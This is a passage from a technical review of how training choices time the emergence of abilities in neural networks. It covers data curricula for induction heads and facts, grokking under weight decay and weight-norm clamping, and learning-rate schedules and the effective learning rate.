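Where in the corpus a passage came from made little difference. The researchers replaced the influential passages at steps 1,400 to 1,500 with influential ones from earlier or later in training, and all the replacements worked better than random passages. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' results, because a repetitive XML file contains the same pattern wherever it comes from, but the network's response to that pattern may change during training. The deletions and duplications all took place shortly before the heads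 formed or while they were forming, so they don't test whether the same passages would do harm much earlier.

Induction scores in the 14-million-weight model still rose when the researchers randomly masked 95% of the passages during part of the formation period, so no small set of passages was essential. The selected passages seem to affect how quickly induction develops, though it seems ordinary text would produce it anyway.

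Artificial passages can have the same effect. The researchers had a language model describe the patterns in the top passages and write programs to generate similar text. Inserting this text raised the induction scores at the end of the training interval by 10% to 16%. Patterns found with the smallest model worked better in the largest model than patterns found with the largest model itself. The scores were 0.558 and 0.521, compared with 0.508 without any inserted text.

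### Training on artificial data before text

Models can also train on artificial data before any natural text, which researchers call pre-pretraining. Baherwani and colleagues tested two kinds of artificial data on models with 160 million weights: strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is eventually closed, and data from cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to local rules. The models then trained on 10 billion tokens of web text. Every ten training steps, the researchers gave the model a fixed prompt for each skill and checked whether its most likely next token was correct.

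Both kinds of artificial data brought forward the ability to complete a word that had appeared earlier in the prompt, which is what induction heads do. Neither consistently brought forward the ability to continue a numbered list, perhaps because that also requires knowing the order of the numbers. In one seed, the ability to identify who receives something in a sentence about two people appeared after training on cellular automata but not after training on brackets or on text alone. No model learned to copy a longer string within the 5,000 steps of text training. Baherwani and colleagues warn that their four seeds are too few for firm conclusions.

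Whether the first skill really came earlier depends on the training clock:

| Data before text | Extra tokens | Extra updates |
|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 33 million | 500 |
| Cellular automata | 164 million | 5,000 |

The skill still came earlier when Baherwani and colleagues counted the 164 million extra tokens of cellular automata, because these added less than 2% to the 10 billion tokens of text. But training on cellular automata first did not reduce the total number of updates needed to learn the skill. The cellular automata batches were small, so this first phase took as many updates as the entire text phase, and a network trained on text alone learned the skill in fewer updates than that.

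### Starting with uneven data

Pre-pretraining uses data unlike the final task. A curriculum can also start with an uneven sample of the task itself, and the reason this works is easy to see for one mathematical problem.

In the sparse parity problem, each input is a long row of bits, written as +1 or −1. The answer is the product of k particular bits, and the network has to discover which ones. If every bit is equally likely to be +1 or −1, no single bit tells the network anything about the answer. Now suppose the bits are uneven, with an average of μ instead of 0. The covariance between a bit and the answer is then

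μ^(k−1) · (1 − μ²)

for each of the k relevant bits, and still zero for all others. With k = 3 and three quarters of the bits equal to +1, μ is 0.5 and the covariance is about 0.19. The relevant bits now stand out one at a time. Once the network has found them, it can move on to evenly distributed bits.

In *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023), Elisabetta Cornacchia and Elchanan Mossel proved that a curriculum of this kind can greatly reduce the computation needed to learn parities. They also described another class of functions for which changing the distribution a limited number of times does not help. Starting with uneven data therefore helps only if it makes something learnable that is hard to detect in the even data.

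The same idea speeds up the learning of facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer with 44 million weights on biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. They tested the network on new wordings, so it couldn't succeed by memorising sentences. It quickly learned which birthplaces and employers were common overall. It then reached a plateau, where it had learned nothing about individual people, before it began to learn who was born where.

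The plateau lasted longer when there were more people to learn about. With N people, it ended after roughly

0.43 · N^0.81

steps, or about 1,100 steps for 16,000 people and 3,400 for 64,000. During the plateau the network was learning to attend to the person's name when it predicted an attribute. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new network the attention patterns of a trained one, the plateau disappeared. Attention patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network, because at that stage attention went mainly to words showing which attribute came next and too little to the name.

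Every biography requires the same attention pattern, so repetition should shorten this plateau as it does in the simpler task with random vectors. Zucchet and colleagues therefore made some people appear more often than others, with the i-th person's frequency proportional to i^(−α). At α = 0 everyone appears equally often, and larger values make the frequencies more uneven. Values between 0.6 and 0.8 gave the shortest plateau for every population size they tried. Higher values lengthened it again, probably because the network overfitted to the most common people.

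Here too, the network later learns the rarer cases more slowly, but a schedule can avoid this by training on a small group first and then on everyone equally. With 128,000 people and 16,000 steps, such a schedule reached 94.9% accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues trained another network on only 83,000 people throughout, to check that the gain didn't come simply from having fewer people to learn about. It reached 97.7% on those people, which is 63.3% across all 128,000. Most of these comparisons used a single seed, although the first experiments varied little between seeds.

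This schedule works partly because the people in the first group stay in the data. When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a finished network on new people only, its knowledge of the old ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, well before it learned much about the new ones. Its attention patterns hardly changed, so the network kept its general method of recall but lost the stored facts. Mixing in old biographies prevented only part of the loss.

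### Sorting an entire corpus

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested curricula at a larger scale by training Pythia models with 14 to 410 million weights on 300 billion tokens from the Pile. Every model saw the same 2,048-token passages, but the order varied. One order was random, and the others sorted passages by the age at which people typically learn their words, by how common the words are, or by how varied the verbs are. Each of these measures correlated with how hard a passage was for trained models to predict.

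The orders had different effects on a test of English grammar, in which a model should give a higher probability to the correct sentence of a pair. Averaged over the model sizes, the main differences from random order at the end of training were:

| Order | Grammatical ability | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Verb variety, low to high | Questions with a missing object ("what Ann bought", not "what Ann bought the book") | +9 points |
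| Verb variety, low to high | Verbs that can mean causing something ("broke the vase", not "vanished the vase") | +4 to +5 points |
| Word frequency, rare to common | Phrases such as "at least" and "at most" | −14 points |
| Word frequency, rare to common | Words such as "ever" in sentences with "only" | −4 points |
| Word frequency, rare to common | Leaving out a repeated noun | −3 points |

Sorting by age of acquisition did not consistently help or hurt. Verb variety helped with questions most in models with 14 to 70 million weights and did not help at 410 million.

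Elgaar and Amiri also asked whether the order of the data changed the broad course of training. They computed 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint and fitted a model that assigned every checkpoint to one of five phases. Networks with 14 million weights went through the same sequence of phases under all four data orders, but spent different amounts of time in each phase. Sorting by word frequency lengthened one phase, and the other two curricula lengthened a different one. Five phases are a coarse description of training on 300 billion tokens, so individual abilities could still appear in a different order within a phase.

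Curricula may help small models partly by avoiding a late decline in performance. Under random order, the loss of the smaller models fell and then rose late in training. At the same time, the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into word probabilities, became dominated by a few directions. The curricula largely avoided this change. Results from the different orders still looked similar after 10 to 60 billion tokens, so a shorter experiment would have missed most of the effect.

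The direction of sorting matters too. When Elgaar and Amiri trained a small model on the passages with the most verb variety first, it lost much of the advantage of the usual order. But the results can't be attributed to verbs or word frequency alone, because sorting also rearranges the sources of the text. Rare words are common in code, so the word-frequency curriculum put much of the GitHub material near the start and much of the ordinary web text near the end. The poor results on "at least" and "at most" could come from having little everyday prose early in training.

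### Blocking an ability for part of training

An older experiment blocked an internal structure directly, without changing the data. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) studied BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. At one point in training, some attention heads abruptly begin to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The loss drops steeply at the same time, and the model then gains grammatical abilities.

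To find out whether those abilities depend on the heads, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + c · (attention between grammatically related words)

A positive c penalizes this kind of attention during training. Setting c back to zero removes the penalty, so the researchers could suppress the structure for as long as they wanted.

Permanently suppressing grammatical attention harmed the model's grammatical abilities, which suggests that they need this kind of attention to develop normally. But suppressing it briefly early in training, then training normally, produced a better model than never suppressing it. Chen and colleagues concluded that grammatical attention competes with other useful features while the network is learning, so holding it back for a while gives those features a chance to develop.

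### Delay or different outcome?

An intervention causes a pure delay if the ability arrives later but reaches the same level once normal training resumes, and other abilities end up unaffected. The deletions in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* come closest to this. Models trained with passages deleted and models trained with passages duplicated eventually reached similar induction scores. Duplication had no clear effect on general language modelling or the recall of facts.

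Even so, the networks sometimes differed internally. In the 160-million-weight model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 after an intervention while other heads became stronger. In the 14-million-weight model, no head changed by more than about 0.1. A researcher who tracked only the first head in the larger model might conclude that the intervention had destroyed the ability, when it had moved to other heads.

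A long delay can also look like a permanent loss if the run ends too soon. Lee and colleagues stopped at 15,000 steps, so induction heads that failed to form after very early practice might have appeared later. In the experiments on facts, every network trained for a fixed number of steps, and those that left the plateau sooner had more steps left to learn about people. A network trained evenly from the start might catch up with further training, so the difference at the end could still come from a delay.

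Elgaar and Amiri's grammar results are harder to classify because their networks ended training on different text. The word-frequency curriculum led to poor results on "at least" and "at most" even though it ended with plenty of ordinary web text, so the early data may have had a lasting effect. Training all the networks on the same shuffled text for a while at the end would show whether the gap closes.

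The strongest reason to expect a different outcome is that the network has learned a different solution. Zucchet and colleagues cite an experiment by Park and colleagues (2024) in which transformers learned from sequences generated by a mixture of random processes. Using fewer processes shortened the plateau, but the solutions the transformers learned worked less well on unfamiliar data. The ability had arrived earlier by the usual measure, but the network had learned a narrower rule that happened to work on the training data.

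## How do weight decay and learning rate set the time of grokking?

Grokking can shift by thousands of steps even when the data and their order stay the same. In one set of experiments on addition modulo 97, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 moved grokking from about step 12,700 to about step 2,100. Weight decay and the learning rate together determine how fast a network's weights can shrink, and in the simplest theory of grokking, the delay before grokking is the time this shrinking takes.

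### Why the weights shrink before the network generalises

At first the network memorises the training pairs more or less one by one, as a lookup table would, and its weights grow large. Researchers usually measure the weights' overall size by the norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

Once the network answers every training pair correctly and with high confidence, little error remains and the gradient nearly disappears. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, and the gradient restores only those that the training answers depend on. Training accuracy stays at 100% while the network slowly changes.

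For the network to generalise, the relative sizes of its weights have to change. In a simple network, shrinking all the weights by the same factor makes the answers less confident but leaves the same answer on top. Weight decay changes the relative sizes because some solutions need less weight than others. A lookup table needs more weight for every pair it stores. The circular method that Nanda and colleagues found uses the same few components for all pairs, so it can give equally confident answers with smaller weights. Weight decay shrinks both solutions, but because of this advantage the circular method gradually replaces the lookup table.

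In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark argued that networks generalise at moderate weight norms and that weight decay takes them there in a time proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay coefficient. Varma and colleagues (2023) described grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one.

### The weight-decay clock

To estimate the delay, suppose that the gradient is exactly zero after memorisation. Each update then multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ, so after t updates the norm is

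norm(t) = norm_mem · (1 − ηλ)^t ≈ norm_mem · e^(−ηλt)

where norm_mem is the norm at memorisation. If the network generalises once the norm has fallen to norm_gen, then

delay ≈ (1/ηλ) · ln(norm_mem / norm_gen)

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) tracked the weight norm in 14 networks with a clear delay between memorisation and grokking. At grokking, the norm was typically 42% of its value at memorisation. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, the formula then gives a delay of 1,000 · ln(1/0.42), or about 870 updates. Halving either the learning rate or the weight decay doubles this delay. The starting norm matters much less because the formula takes its logarithm, so doubling it adds only about 690 updates.

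Momentum can speed up this clock. In an optimizer with momentum β, each push on a weight carries over into later updates, with β times its strength in the next one, β² in the one after that, and so on. If the pull of weight decay passes through the momentum as well, a single pull of size ηλw eventually adds up to

ηλw · (1 + β + β² + …) = ηλw / (1 − β)

and the delay becomes

delay ≈ ((1 − β)/ηλ) · ln(norm_mem / norm_gen)

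*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) derives this factor from an exact solution for linear models. The factor doesn't apply when the optimizer subtracts weight decay directly from the weights, as AdamW does, the variant of Adam that most grokking experiments use. With β = 0.95, the two ways of applying weight decay differ about twentyfold in speed at the same learning rate and weight decay. Comparing λ between two experiments therefore means little unless we know how each optimizer applies it.

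Kim also tested the formula on a small nonlinear network trained on addition modulo 17, using 27 combinations of η, λ and β. In the runs that reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs, the time to reach it was almost exactly proportional to (1 − β)/ηλ. All the runs shared one seed, and Kim started them with unusually large weights so that they would memorise first.

### Testing the clock on addition modulo 97

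*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of weight decay in one-layer transformers. The networks trained on half of the pairs with AdamW and a learning rate of 0.001, with ten seeds for each value of λ. A network counted as having grokked once its accuracy on the unseen pairs passed 99%.

| λ | Runs that grokked | Mean step of grokking | Delay after memorising | Delay from the formula |
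|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 12,700 | 12,100 | 9,700 |
| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 4,900 | 4,200 | 3,900 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 3,150 | 2,100 | 2,400 |
| 1.0 | 10 of 10 | 2,100 | 990 | 1,150 |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 | 43,700 | – | – |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 | – | – | – |

The delays in the fourth column are approximate because they are back-calculated from a norm-adjusted time that Truong and colleagues report. The last column shows the formula's result for their measured norms.

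The time to grokking was six times as long at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1.0, not ten times as long, as it would be if it were proportional to 1/λ. Truong and colleagues attribute this to the norms, which also depend on λ, but the norms they report would only reduce the factor from 10 to about 8.5. Most of the difference seems to come from memorisation, which is included in the time to grokking and took about 600 steps at λ = 0.1 and about 1,100 at λ = 1.0. The delay after memorisation was about twelve times as long at λ = 0.1, slightly more than the tenfold change in 1/λ.

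The formula comes within about 20% of the measured delays, even though it has no fitted constants. But it uses the norm after grokking, which nobody knows in advance. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay*. They fitted two constants to one combination of settings and used them to predict the delay in 26 runs with other settings. The delays varied 41-fold, and the predictions were off by 17.7% on average. For addition modulo 53, the average error was 67%.

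The two studies disagree about how fast the norm falls under AdamW. The squared norm should fall at a rate of 2ηλ per update, but the first study measured 1.41ηλ and the second about 0.48ηλ. Some of this gap comes from the curve fitting. The first study fitted a curve that could level off above zero, while the second fitted a steady exponential decline, which gives a lower rate if the real curve flattens.

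The failures at low and high λ have different causes. At λ = 0.01 the runs stopped after 15,000 steps. If the norm has to fall by the same proportion as at λ = 0.1, the formula predicts grokking near step 100,000, so these runs were far too short to show whether it would happen. At λ = 2.0 the norm was already about as low at memorisation as at the end of training, so there was almost nothing left to shrink. The three runs that did grok at this setting took longer than any run at λ = 0.1. At λ = 5.0 weight decay was too strong for the network to reach a memorising solution with large weights.

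How much weight decay is too much depends on the network and optimizer. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a model with only 12,000 weights learned addition modulo 10. It grokked in 20% of runs with no weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and none at 1.0, though 1.0 worked for every seed in the modulo-97 transformers. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), the best value for a network trained with plain stochastic gradient descent was 0.001, and doubling it stopped the network from even memorising. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) also reports failures both above and below a useful range.

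The theory does not fully explain why the delay differs between tasks. When Truong and colleagues switched from addition to multiplication modulo 97, the delay grew from about 960 steps to 3,320. They attribute this to a larger norm ratio, but the ratio's logarithm was only about 1.2 times as large, while the delay was 3.5 times as long, so multiplication must be slower for some other reason that the formula leaves out. The theory fits better on a task with no norm gap. When small networks learned the product of three hidden bits, the norm was higher at the end than at memorisation, and accuracy on unseen examples rose together with training accuracy in all 15 runs.

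### How strongly does each setting matter?

Longer runs give a better picture of weak weight decay. In *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026), networks learned addition and multiplication at the same time, with up to 250,000 steps to do so. All the runs with nonzero weight decay grokked, and the mean times for addition were:

| λ | Step of grokking |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98,000 |
| 0.2 | 45,200 |
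| 0.3 | 28,500 |
| 0.5 | 16,300 |
| 1.0 | 13,300 |

Increasing weight decay (λ) fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, made grokking six times as fast, which is close to the fivefold speedup expected if grokking time is proportional to 1/λ. Doubling λ from 0.5 to 1.0 cut the time by less than a fifth. If training had stopped at 50,000 steps, grokking would have seemed never to happen at λ = 0.1.

Kataria's full study covers many more combinations of settings and finds a weaker effect of both weight decay and learning rate. It trained networks with two hidden layers on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97, for up to 150,000 steps. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked, and their times roughly followed

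T ∝ λ^(−0.64) · η^(−0.50) · D^(−2.04) · H^(−0.27)

where D is the share of pairs in the training set and H is the width of the network. The clock predicts an exponent of −1 for both λ and η. Under Kataria's fit, ten times the weight decay makes grokking 4.4 times as fast instead of 10, and ten times the learning rate makes it 3.2 times as fast. Doubling the share of training pairs has about the same effect as multiplying weight decay by nine.

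The smaller exponents have several likely causes. T includes the time to memorise, which doesn't follow the clock. Some networks trained on 97% of the pairs, which leaves little room for a delay, and Kataria found that weight decay matters less when training data is plentiful. The fit also leaves out the 59 runs that hadn't grokked by the end. Fewer than 60% of runs grokked at λ = 0.1, compared with nearly all at 1.0 or above, so the omission mostly removes slow runs with weak decay and makes λ look less important than it is. Even for the remaining runs, the formula explains only 73% of the variation in the logarithm of T.

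Kataria conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1, memorisation is stable and the network won't generalise however long it trains. The evidence is weak, because many of the networks with a weight decay of 0.1 did grok, and in the longer multi-task runs all of them did.

The effect of the learning rate varies even more between experiments. In the modulo-97 transformers with λ = 1.0, Truong and colleagues found:

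| η | Mean step of grokking | Step × η |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 840 | 1.7 |
| 0.001 | 1,760 | 1.8 |
| 0.0005 | 5,280 | 2.6 |
| 0.0002 | 35,680 | 7.1 |
| 0.0001 | 100,350 | 10.0 |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0001 made grokking take 57 times as long, far more than the tenfold slowdown that the clock predicts. The last column shows the summed learning rate at grokking, which the clock predicts would be constant. It rises sixfold, so measuring training time by summed learning rate doesn't remove the difference between these runs. Truong and colleagues suggest that the norm at memorisation also changes with the learning rate, but don't test this explanation.

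### Holding the norm in place

These experiments change the settings and observe the norm, so they can't show whether the norm itself controls the timing. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) intervened on the norm directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They used a network with one hidden layer, and the task in the main experiment was addition modulo 59.

They first let the network train freely. The norm at grokking varied by only 1–2% when they changed the share of training pairs from 30% to 65%. With weight decay at λ = 3, the time to grokking changed sevenfold across a tenfold range of learning rates, but the norm at grokking stayed between 48.7 and 49.1. The learning rate mainly changed how quickly the network reached this norm. Weight decay changed the norm itself, from about 63 at λ = 0.3 to 55 at λ = 1.

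This looks like a threshold that the network must reach before it can generalise. To find out, Truong and colleagues clamped the norm. From a point after memorisation onwards, they multiplied all the weights by a common factor after every update, so that the norm stayed at a chosen multiple ρ of its usual value at grokking. The weights could still change relative to one another. These are the median steps of grokking, with 16 seeds per setting:

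| Held norm (ρ) | η = 0.001 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 587 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 1,256 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 8,007 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | 16,893 |

The network grokked at all four norms, so there is no threshold in this range, but grokking took much longer at higher norms. Up to a ρ of about 1.25, the grokking time was roughly proportional to e^(7.6ρ), so it about doubled with each increase of 0.1 in ρ. Other moduli gave nearly the same exponent. At ρ = 1.30, the time was about 30% below what the exponential predicts.

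Truong and colleagues summarise the result by saying that the norm changes the time of grokking 19-fold and the learning rate changes it twofold. The 19-fold figure compares ρ = 0.85 with ρ = 1.30 at η = 0.001, so it includes a point beyond the range where the exponential holds. It's also slightly too low, because some seeds at ρ = 1.30 hadn't grokked when the runs ended at 30,000 steps. At η = 0.008, the time changes 29-fold over the same range of norms.

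The learning rate had a small effect partly because of the clamp. In free training, a higher learning rate makes the weights shrink faster, but the clamp prevents this. With the clamp, an eightfold increase in the learning rate sped up grokking by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2, depending on ρ.

When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once and then let the norm change freely, it drifted back and the time to grokking stayed within about 15% of normal. Clamping the norm at ρ = 1.00 didn't delay grokking either, so the repeated rescaling itself doesn't cause the delay.

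They acknowledge that holding the norm low may just act like stronger weight decay, since free runs with higher λ also grok earlier and at lower norms. They argue that the delays at high norms are different because weight decay can't produce those norms at grokking. But the free runs in this comparison all had λ of 1 or more, and their run at λ = 0.3 grokked at a norm of about 63, the same as the clamp at ρ = 1.15. Only the highest clamped norm, 71, is clearly outside the range they observed in free training.

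An earlier version of the experiment ended at 20,000 steps. No network at ρ = 1.30 had grokked by then, and the team concluded that a high norm prevents grokking. Longer runs showed that a high norm only delays it. The runs in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* may also have been too short. All three ordinary runs grokked, but none of six did when the researchers froze the norm or removed weight decay at memorisation. The frozen norm was about 2.3 times the norm at which the ordinary runs grokked, far beyond the range of the clamping experiment, so the delay could have been much longer than the runs.

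### Grokking without weight decay

Evidence is mixed on whether networks can grok without weight decay (λ = 0), where the delay would be infinite if weight decay were the only cause of grokking. *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* reports no grokking without weight decay. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) reports the same for addition modulo 71, where a weight decay of 0.0002 was enough to produce it. But two of the ten smallest models in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* grokked without weight decay. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), transformers without weight decay also generalised on addition modulo 97, slowly and after a long period of overfitting, while those with a weight decay of 1 or 2 needed fewer than 6,000 steps.

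Some process other than weight decay must therefore be able to move a network from memorising to generalising. This may happen because the usual classification loss never quite reaches zero, so small gradients keep changing the weights after accuracy reaches 100%. Kim says that the weight-decay clock doesn't explain these cases.

Grokking doesn't require the norm to fall either. Truong and colleagues cite Golechha (2024), who found grokking on images of handwritten digits and on film reviews without weight decay and while the norm rose. They also cite Notsawo and colleagues (2025), who produced grokking by penalising properties other than the norm, such as the number of nonzero weights. The norm often grew while those networks generalised. Truong and colleagues accept these results and limit their claim to networks in which the norm controls the size of the outputs.

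### Layer normalisation and the effective learning rate

That limit excludes many transformers, which use layer normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers passing through the network to a standard size. If all the weights just before this step double, the rescaling cancels the effect on the output. A large norm in those weights is therefore a poor guide to how the network behaves.

Truong and colleagues checked this with a one-layer attention model. With layer normalisation, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% as they changed the share of training pairs, compared with 1–2% in the simpler network. Only the last weight matrix, whose size still affects the output, had a fairly constant norm. Holding any one group of weights at a higher or lower norm changed the timing by a factor of two at most. When they removed the normalisation, the total norm again had a strong effect, and raising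 ρ from 0.85 to 1.15 increased the median time from 718 steps to about 74,000.

Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue that the important variable is the effective learning rate, meaning the size of an update relative to the size of the weights. An update of size 0.1 turns the weights by about 0.1° if their norm is 50, and by half as much if it is 100. Shrinking the weights therefore lets each update turn them further, which could speed up grokking even if the norm had no other effect.

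The clamping experiment shows that the effective learning rate can't be the main cause of the delay, at least in the network without normalisation. Raising ρ from 1.00 to 1.15 made grokking 3.3 times as slow at η = 0.001, and doubling the learning rate then saved only 8% of the time. AdamW's updates are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so if only their size relative to the norm mattered, doubling the learning rate would have more than made up for the 15% higher norm.

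It may matter more in networks with layer normalisation. In these networks, the overall size of the weights before a normalisation step doesn't affect the outputs, so it can affect learning only through how far each update turns the weights. The frozen runs in *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* are consistent with this. The weights of ordinary networks had turned about 47° from the memorising solution when the networks grokked, but the weights of networks with a frozen norm or no weight decay had turned only about 12° by the end.

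### Different mechanisms, the same clock

Even a delay exactly proportional to 1/ηλ doesn't reveal what the network is doing during that delay. Kim's linear model shows this most clearly, because it can't learn new features. It only learns how much weight to give each part of a fixed description of the input.

The model has 60 weights and 8 training examples. The examples determine 8 independent combinations of the weights. Another 12 combinations affect answers to new inputs but not the training answers, and the remaining 40 affect neither. The 12 combinations start with random values that cause errors on new inputs. The training examples can't correct these values, so the errors disappear only as weight decay shrinks the weights. Training error therefore falls within a few hundred updates, while test error falls much later, at the pace of weight decay. When Kim enlarged the leftover random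 part of the weights partway through training, all the training answers stayed the same, but the delay grew by about 1,100 updates for a tenfold increase, as the formula predicts.

In other theories, a similar timescale comes from feature learning. In Tian's account, the output layer first fits the training data using the hidden layer's random features. Without weight decay, a perfect fit would leave no error signal from which the hidden layer could learn better features. Weight decay keeps the fit slightly imperfect, and the remaining error gives the hidden layer a signal roughly proportional to λ. Weight decay therefore directly drives the learning of the general solution, as well as gradually removing the memorised one.

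Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, developed a related theory for networks with one hidden layer. If the network's current features can express some part of the right answer with strength Λ, the share of that part still missing after the initial fit is

2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

with λ in suitable units. For λ = 0.01, this is 2% if Λ is 1 and 17% if Λ is 0.1. The leftover error is therefore proportionally largest where the existing features are weakest. It strengthens the features that would reduce it, while weight decay pulls them back. The equations for this contest again give a time proportional to 1/ηλ when weight decay is weak, and Pracher and colleagues found this pattern in an 84-by-90 grid of learning rates and weight decays.

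They point out that linear models show the same timing, so distinguishing their theory from one with fixed features requires looking inside the network. In Pracher and colleagues' networks, features suited to modular addition kept developing after training accuracy had levelled off. Kim also found signs of this in the modulo-17 network. If the features were fixed, one part of the weights should have controlled the delay. That part shrank several times more slowly than the test loss fell, even though the time to grokking followed the clock almost perfectly.

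## What changes when the learning rate falls and the data mixture shifts late in training?

The weight-decay clock for grokking assumes a constant learning rate, but developers of language models nearly always lower the rate as training goes on. Many also switch to more carefully selected data near the end. Test scores often rise sharply in this last phase. A behaviour that first appears then could come from the new data, the lower learning rate or the additional training.

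### Cosine and warmup-stable-decay schedules

Two schedules are common. After a short warmup, a cosine schedule lowers the rate along half a cosine wave:

η(t) = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) · [1 + cos(πt/T)]

where t counts updates after the warmup and T is their total number. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule instead holds the rate at its peak for most of the run and then lowers it quickly. If the decay is a straight line to zero that starts at update D, then

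η(t) = η_max for t < D

η(t) = η_max · (T − t)/(T − D) for t ≥ D

Some developers prefer a curve that drops faster at first, so they replace (T − t)/(T − D) with 1 − √x, where x is the fraction of the decay phase completed. In *WSM* (2025), this curve gave better benchmark results than the other shapes tested.

The schedules differ most near the end of training. With decay to zero, the learning rate as a share of its peak is:

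| Training completed | Cosine | WSD, decay over last 30% | WSD, decay over last 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 10% | 67% | 100% |
| 90% | 2.4% | 33% | 100% |
| 95% | 0.6% | 17% | 50% |

The loss under WSD stays above the loss under cosine for most of the run and then falls much faster, as *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) illustrates. In the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), three schedules ended at almost the same loss and with similar benchmark scores. One run can therefore pass a given threshold much later than another and still end up equally good. But the final loss depends on the length of the decay. In *IMU-1* (2026), a decay over 20% of training matched the cosine schedule's training loss of 3.125, while decays over 10% and 30% ended at 3.234 and 3.172.

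### Why the loss drops so quickly

Each update relies on a single batch of examples, so its direction is partly random. At a high learning rate, this randomness keeps knocking the weights away from their best values. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Learning Rate Schedules under Functional Scaling Laws*, split the loss above its lowest achievable value into two parts:

excess loss ≈ S(t) + Σ_j K(t − t_j) · η_j²

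Here t is the summed learning rate so far, and S(t) is the error that remains because the network hasn't learned enough yet. The second part is the noise that updates add. Update j adds noise in proportion to η_j², and K is the share left after further training. Halving the learning rate halves the progress per update but cuts the new noise to a quarter, and the old noise keeps fading.

If the learning rate stays at its peak for 90% of the updates and then falls linearly to zero, the decay phase contributes only about 5% of the summed learning rate. According to the formula, this leaves little room for new learning, so most of the sudden drop in loss must come from removing noise that had hidden earlier progress.

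The same trade-off explains why lowering the rate so late can help. Li and colleagues find that on hard tasks, where learning is slow, the best schedule stays at the highest stable rate for most of training, while on easier tasks the rate should fall from the start. Bordelon and Mori (2026) find the same in *Theory of Optimal Learning Rate Schedules and Scaling Laws*. In Bordelon and Mori's experiments, an image classifier behaved like the hard case and GPT-style language models like the easy one, so the theory doesn't imply that WSD is always best for language models.

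### The effective learning rate

Weight decay also affects how much noise the weights carry, because it changes the effective learning rate, which may play a part in grokking too. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, define it for each weight matrix W as

η_eff = η / ‖W‖

where ‖W‖ is the norm of the matrix. They trained language models with very different learning-rate schedules, some rising, some falling and some oscillating. After every update they rescaled the weights so that η_eff was the same in all the runs.

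The loss curves almost coincided. For a model with 124 million weights, they differed from the reference run by an average of 0.0018 to 0.0026. Changing only the starting-weight seed produced a difference of about 0.011, and changing only the data-order seed produced a difference of about 0.016. Across 26 comparisons, with models of up to a billion weights, the average difference stayed below 0.005.

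Liu and colleagues then used the effective learning rate to explain what weight decay does. Without weight decay, the weight norm grows during training, so the effective rate falls faster than the scheduled rate. Weight decay limits this growth. When they removed weight decay but raised the learning rate to keep the effective rate the same, the loss curve stayed within 0.005 of the original on average. In these models, weight decay therefore affects the loss mainly by keeping the updates large relative to the weights.

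This also suggests that the summed effective learning rate is a better training clock than the summed learning rate. Liu and colleagues fitted a version of the signal-and-noise formula to runs with and without weight decay, and used it to predict the loss under Hyperball, a method that fixes the norm of each weight matrix. The typical error was 0.251 with the ordinary learning rate and 0.021 with the effective one.

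How closely the loss curves match depends on the architecture. They matched about half as closely without a normalisation step inside the attention heads. When Liu and colleagues also held constant the adjustable scale factors in the other normalisation steps, the average difference rose to 0.018, as large as the difference between seeds. They don't have a full explanation for this.

### Acquired early, visible late

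Models with weight decay often have a higher loss than models without it for much of training, then overtake them near the end. Liu and colleagues explain this with the two parts of the formula. A higher effective learning rate speeds up learning but also adds noise, which hides the gain until the rate falls and the noise fades.

They tested this on a model with 135 million parameters, trained with a weight decay of either 0.1 or zero. A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule lowered the learning rate over either the last 10% or the last 30% of training, with the same peak rate and total amount of training. When the learning rate fell over the last 10%, the model with weight decay still had the higher loss at the end. When it fell over the last 30%, the loss of the model with weight decay dropped below the other model's during that period and was lower at the end.

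The runs with the short learning-rate decay spent longer at the full rate, so they had more time to build up the advantage but less time for the noise to fade. Someone who saw only these runs would conclude that weight decay had made the model worse.

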